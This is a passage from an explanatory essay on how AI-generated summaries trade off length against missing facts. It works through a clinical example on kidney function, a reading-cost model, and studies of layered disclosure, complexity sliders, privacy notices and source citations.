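| 0.50 | 31.9% |
| 1.00 | 4.6% |

The small gain with the mildest penalty could be due to chance, but the later drops are too large for that. With the strongest penalty, most responses were only one or two tokens long. Average length otherwise changed little across the three penalties, so the training probably damaged the model in other ways too.

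A better method is to remove claims that are likely to be wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with a reward based on whether its answers contradicted reliable sources.

On average, the biographies shrank by more than half, from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of correct claims therefore rose from 29 to 63 per cent.

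Accuracy tests can favor short answers, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared brief, neutral and detailed answers to 50 questions, using an AI judge to check whether the source documents supported each claim. Brief answers scored higher than detailed ones, but detailed answers scored higher after a correction for length. When an AI judge rates usefulness, it may favor longer texts. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), longer summaries tended to score higher for usefulness and very slightly lower for faithfulness to the record.

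### Reading costs and missing facts

Every fact in a summary takes time to read, and every omission risks leaving out something the reader needs. A simple rule compares the two:

*Include a fact if* *p* × *h* > *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the reader needs the fact, *h* is the harm if it is missing, and *r* is the effort of reading it. The numbers below are invented and measure *h* and *r* only in seconds of staff time. Counting the patient's suffering as well would make the case for including the kidney result even stronger.

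| Fact | Time to read (*r*) | Chance of need (*p*) | Cost if missing (*h*) | Average cost of omission (*p* × *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in kidney function | 4 | 1 in 20 | 36,000 | 1,800 |
| Date of the kidney test | 2 | 1 in 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Broken wrist | 4 | 1 in 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| One vaccination | 3 | 1 in 500 | 60 | 0.12 |

The 36,000 seconds are ten hours of treatment for a complication, and the 60 seconds are the time needed to look something up. Based on these numbers, the summary should include the kidney result and the date of the test, and leave out the wrist and the vaccination. The kidney result would belong there even if the estimate of the time lost by omitting it were 100 times too high, but the margin for including the date is much smaller.

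The rule so far treats each fact separately, but extra facts can distract a reader from important ones. Suppose each additional fact lowers the chance that the doctor notices the kidney result by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds 0.001 × 1,800 = 1.8 seconds to the expected time lost by including any other fact. Including the date now loses 3.8 seconds, while omitting it loses 3, so the summary should omit it.

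How much an omission matters also depends on how easily the reader can find the missing fact. If the doctor could bring up the date in five seconds instead of 60, leaving it out would add only a quarter of a second on average. Faster lookup would help much less with the kidney result, because a doctor who does not know that the patient's kidney function has fallen has no reason to look for it.

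## Layered disclosure: a short answer first, with detail on request

Layered disclosure, also called progressive disclosure, shows readers a short answer first and lets them open further detail if they want it. Facts left out of the short answer are still quick to find, so one output can serve both a hurried doctor and a patient's worried daughter.

### Building the layers

A designer has four things to get right:

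1. *Choose what the first layer must contain.* It needs the answer, plus any fact that would change what the reader does and that they would not think to look for. In the doctor's summary, that includes the fall in kidney function but not the date of the test.
2. *Label what lies beneath.* Readers have to decide whether to open a part before they have read it, and "Kidney function has fallen by over a third" helps them more than "More details".
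3. *Let the reader open one part at a time.* If a single button reveals everything, a doctor who wants one figure gets the whole two pages.
4. *Keep a path to the source.* A link from each part to the original record lets the doctor check the AI system's account of it.

The doctor's summary could start with these 29 words:

> He should avoid ibuprofen and similar tablets for his knee. He takes apixaban, so they could cause serious bleeding, and his kidney function has fallen since March. Paracetamol would be safer.

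Below them, she would see the labels in the first column of the table. Clicking a label would open the text beside it, and a link in that text would open the source.

| Label, always visible | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function has fallen by over a third | His eGFR was 71 in March and 44 in May. Anti-inflammatory tablets could lower it further. | Both laboratory reports |
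| Apixaban makes bleeding more likely | He takes apixaban to prevent a stroke. Ibuprofen would add to the risk of bleeding, especially from the stomach. | Current prescription |
| Other options for his knee | Paracetamol, exercises and a knee support. | Treatment guideline |
| Rest of the record: broken wrist, vaccinations | He broke his wrist in 2019. His vaccinations are up to date. | Hospital letter and vaccination record |

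The answer and the labels together take about 14 seconds to read.

Shortening the summary would save as much time as layering it, but a doctor who wanted the two eGFR readings would have to search the record for them. Headings and bullet points would help her find the readings but leave all 1,000 words on the page.

Follow-up questions in a chat also provide detail on request, but the reader has to think of the question, type it and wait for new text, which may contain new mistakes. A label can alert the doctor to a fact she would not have known to ask about.

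A chatbot can also ask clarifying questions before it answers, but this may change how carefully people read the response. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people who had answered such questions averaged 55.0 seconds reviewing the chatbot's response, compared with 80.7 seconds for those who had not. The first group may have needed less time because the response suited them better, or they may have trusted it more because they had helped to shape it.

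### The expected reading cost

Suppose an AI system splits a 500-word analysis into a first layer of 80 words and a second of 420, and readers open the second layer 20 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented. The average amount of reading is

*first layer* + *chance of opening* × *second layer* = 80 + 0.2 × 420 = 164 words

At 240 words a minute, layered disclosure reduces the average reading time from 125 seconds to 41. Four readers in five finish in 20 seconds, and the fifth reads for the full 125.

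Now suppose that one output in ten has a vital caveat that appears only in the second layer. The share of outputs in which the reader misses it is

*chance of a caveat* × *chance of not opening* = 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent

This assumes that everyone who opens the second layer notices the caveat, and that readers are no more likely to open it when it contains something vital. Showing all 500 words would not reduce the figure to zero, because hurried readers overlook things. If they overlooked three caveats in ten, they would miss a caveat in 3 per cent of outputs.

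The assumption about need matters most. Suppose good labels lead readers to open the second layer 90 per cent of the time when it contains a vital caveat and about 12 per cent of the time when it does not. They still open 20 per cent of second layers and read 164 words on average, but they miss a caveat in only 1 per cent of outputs. If a reassuring first layer instead leads readers to open only 5 per cent of the second layers that contain a vital caveat, they miss a caveat in 9.5 per cent of outputs.

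Labels may also affect whether readers keep opening layers. When opening is unrelated to need, 2 of every 20 openings reveal a vital caveat, compared with 9 of 20 with the better labels. A doctor who finds nothing important in nine out of ten layers may reasonably stop opening them.

### From training wheels to explanations on request

In early work on this idea, Carroll and Carrithers's *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (1984) tested a commercial word processor with some functions disabled. Beginners rarely needed these functions, which could lead them into errors. In two experiments, beginners learned more efficiently with the simplified version, whether they learned by using the program or by following a manual. Hiding facts in a summary is riskier, because a doctor may need a hidden fact the first time she reads it, while a beginner loses little by not having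 an advanced function in the first week.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) applied the idea to explanations of AI. Their tool, the E-meter, estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The more transparent version also coloured each word as the person typed, to show how it affected the estimate. Both used the same statistical model, which scored individual words and was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

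The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 74. Participants first watched an animation of each version and expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (an average rating of 4.57 against 4.24). They then used both versions while writing about an emotional experience. Afterwards, their preferences were split evenly, 37 to 37, between the coloured words and the gauge alone, and they found neither version significantly more trustworthy or demanding. People who judge an explanation from a demonstration may therefore want more detail than they do after using it.

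Only some of their reasons supported hiding the detail. Thirteen people found the colours distracting, which is a good reason to hide them until someone asks. But about a quarter of those who preferred the gauge wrongly thought that it took the context of the whole text into account. The gauge also hid mistakes. One participant lost confidence in the coloured version because it marked "isolated", the word that expressed their most negative thought, as unimportant. With only the gauge, that participant would have had no reason to doubt the estimate.

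In a second study, 12 students used the E-meter while thinking aloud. Half saw the colours as they typed, and half saw them only after finishing and clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several wanted to see only the most important words. Four thought the colours contradicted the gauge, in some cases because they expected a simple count of positive and negative words. The model actually gave some words much more weight than others.

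One student pointed at the button again and asked whether clicking it would show more. Springer and Whittaker proposed a series of layers for such users, but did not test it: the gauge, then a sentence on the method, then the most influential words, then the rest. Clicking the button was part of the session, so the study does not show how many people would have clicked it unprompted.

### A slider for complexity

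A reader can also control an answer by swapping it for a simpler or more advanced version. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) tested a chatbot with a five-level complexity slider. Each answer started at level 3 and changed when the reader moved the slider, and the chatbot highlighted the sentences that differed most. They compared it with the same chatbot without a slider.

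The 16 participants, mostly academics with a background in science or engineering, used each version for up to 15 minutes to explore a scientific topic they knew little about. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility, and thirteen said the ordinary chatbot's answers varied in complexity, sometimes with too much or too little information or jargon. Seven typed requests for a particular level of complexity, including four who had not yet seen the slider, so the slider did not prompt all of these requests.

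The levels themselves were less successful, and ten participants wanted them to be more distinct. Panigrahi and August then had five model configurations answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. The table shows how often each measure rose at every step.

| Model | Jargon | Number of facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
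| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |

Five answers in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 times, so the models did much better than chance on each measure. However, they controlled length far more reliably than content, so a reader who moved the slider up would nearly always get more words but often no more facts. The participants had used GPT-5 mini, which never raised all three measures at every step. This probably explains why some levels seemed so similar to them.

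The study shows that people liked having control, but it did not test what they understood, whether they found answers faster or whether they would keep using the slider. Unlike layers, a slider replaces the whole answer when someone moves from level 3 to level 4, so they have to find out what changed.

### Expandable outputs in tests and everyday use

The best evidence on understanding comes from people checking an AI system's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people each looked for errors in ten solutions to school maths problems. Those who revealed the solution one step at a time were right 80.6 per cent of the time and took about 60 seconds per problem, compared with 73.5 per cent and 64.7 seconds for those who saw the whole solution as text.

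The step-by-step version also had coloured numbers and a summary of the problem, so revealing the text gradually may not have caused the improvement. The experiment suggests that text is easier to check in small portions, but participants needed to go through the steps to find an error, so it does not show what happens when readers can stop after the first portion.

In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), thirty social scientists and students searched for publications and data, once with an AI summary above the results and once without. The page showed four lines of the summary, about half of it, and participants could expand it to read the rest. They did so an average of 0.97 times per task, and made about 5.3 searches per task, so they expanded a summary roughly once every five searches.

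Most participants seemed content with this. The average rating for the summaries' length was 5.67 out of 7, and 15 participants preferred having summaries, while 8 preferred not having them. But the summaries did not significantly improve workload, usefulness, satisfaction or confidence. The study compared the summaries only with having no summary, so it cannot show whether hiding half of the text helped.

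Asta is a research assistant that answers scientific questions with a report. Each section shows a title and a one-sentence summary, and opens when the reader clicks it. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of repeated use of Asta and a related tool that finds papers, covering February to August 2025, in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. Readers skipped the introduction 43 per cent of the time and opened sections out of order in 52.4 per cent of reports, which suggests that they used the titles and summaries to find what they wanted.

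About half of the people who used these reports (50.5 per cent) went back to an earlier one, typically hours later. A reader who returns for one detail benefits from being able to open just that section. However, Asta had no version with all the text visible, so the layers may have had nothing to do with why people returned. In written comments, users complained most often about a lack of depth and problems with citations.

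### Readers who never open the second layer

The main objection to layered disclosure is that readers may take the first layer for the whole answer. Website privacy policies are a large test of this. McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that an average policy took ten minutes to read. By then, several companies had adopted layered notices, in which a one-screen overview links to the full policy.

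McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), gave each of 749 people one version of a privacy policy and asked four questions about it. The policies came from six companies, and three of these companies' policies were tested in both a full and a layered version. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged across those three companies.

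| Question | Full policy only | Layered notice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 95% | 78% |
| Is there a link for opting out of marketing emails? | 56% | 47% |
| May the company share your email address for marketing? | 55% | 57% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 35% | 28% |

By a rough calculation, only the difference for cookies is too large to be explained by chance. McDonald and colleagues reported a wider gap for telemarketing, 39 per cent against 28, but their figure for full policies included the three companies that had no layered notice.

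People with a full policy could easily answer the cookie question by scanning for the word. One layered notice mentioned cookies only in a remark about turning them off in the browser, and 69 per cent of its readers answered correctly. The full policy was one click away, but McDonald and colleagues inferred from such answers that few people had opened it. In an earlier test of another format, they had also noticed that people rarely expanded the details.

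People with layered notices answered faster and rated the policy as easier to understand (4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for full policies), but their answers were less accurate overall. A short first layer can therefore make readers feel better informed even though they know less. These participants had a specific question to answer, and someone who reads a summary without one has even less reason to open the next layer. A doctor responsible for a patient may be more willing to open it, because the doctor has more at stake than a volunteer reading about website cookies.

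In newer records, few people follow links to sources. Asta's users clicked through to a paper from about 4 to 6 per cent of reports, depending on the report's quality. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed searches from March 2025, when some results pages began with an AI summary. The summary roughly halved the odds that people clicked on a result. For searches that were not questions, it also made the odds of ending the session about 60 per cent higher. On a phone, the summary might list no sources until the user tapped "Show more".

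Readers who don't click for more detail may still have learned enough. Many people probably ended their search because the summary had answered their question, and the excerpts from papers that Asta shows beside its claims may be all that a reader needs. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment with several ways of displaying a chatbot's sources, found that people clicked least (0.32 times per person) when they could preview a source by moving the pointer over its number, compared with 0.85 times when they had to open a collapsed list. Some people with the preview may have seen enough to decide against reading further.

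Hiding sources may still be a disadvantage when there are many of them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with help from an AI system and were randomly assigned different displays of its sources. As the number of citations grew, people with a permanent sidebar scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence than people with the other displays, including a collapsed list. The sidebar placed each source beside the claim it supported, so the position of the sources may have helped as much as their visibility. An automated system scored the essays. Participants had to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason to look at them than most readers do.

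Visible text can go unread too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not read AI explanations in detail. The researchers also suspect, from their own experience, that people notice that a source exists without paying much attention to its content. If so, a link can make an answer look reliable to someone who never opens it.

Detailed links to evidence may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people wrote about research papers with the help of an AI system. When the interface matched each of the AI's claims to the evidence, people trusted the system less but did not rely on it significantly less. The researchers suggest that people may have lacked the time or attention to make extensive edits while learning a new interface.

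### Warnings first, and labels that say what is hidden

One way to answer the objection is to put decisive warnings in the first layer. In the invented example, a 15-word caveat in one output in ten would add an average of 1.5 words per output, which take less than half a second to read. Everyone who read the first layer carefully would see the caveat.

This worked in one case in the privacy study. The layered notice for the publisher O'Reilly had the opt-out link in its short overview, and 92 per cent of readers answered the question about it correctly, in an average of 2.2 minutes. They were almost as accurate as readers of the full policy, 93 per cent of whom answered correctly but took an average of 3.4 minutes.

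This depends on the AI system identifying which caveats are decisive. If it identifies three-quarters of them and leaves the rest in the second layer, readers still miss a decisive caveat in 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 2 per cent of outputs. Putting every possible warning in the first layer makes it long again, and the doctor has to pick out the kidney result from a list of routine cautions.

Another response is to label what is hidden, which helps with caveats that the system has not identified as decisive. The label has to describe the content in words the reader understands. Microsoft's layered notice labelled its link for opting out of emails "Web form", and only 18 per cent of readers answered correctly that such a link existed. "Stop marketing emails" would have been only one word longer. In the doctor's summary, labelling the link "Kidney function has fallen by over a third" instead of "Laboratory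 results" gives her the essential fact even if she never clicks.

A system could also decide itself when to show more detail. *Less or More* (2025) tested this with explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. People were less satisfied with structured explanations shown adaptively than with ordinary text that was always visible. But structured explanations that were always visible scored almost as low, so people may have disliked the format more than the adaptive display. An adaptive system will also leave an important caveat hidden if it doesn't recognise it.

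A hospital could check its section labels by comparing how often doctors open the section on kidney function when the result is abnormal and when it is normal. If they open it 20 per cent of the time in both cases, the labels are not helping them decide when to open it. The hospital could not learn this from the overall rate, because a low rate is harmless if doctors skip only what they do not need.

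The hospital would also need an experiment to find out whether layers improve decisions. It could randomly assign doctors one of three versions of the same analysis: all 500 words, the first 80 words alone, or both layers with labels. In some cases, the decisive caveat would appear only after the first 80 words. The researchers would record how long each doctor took and whether she chose a safe drug. Several months later, they would check whether she still used the summaries and opened the second layer.
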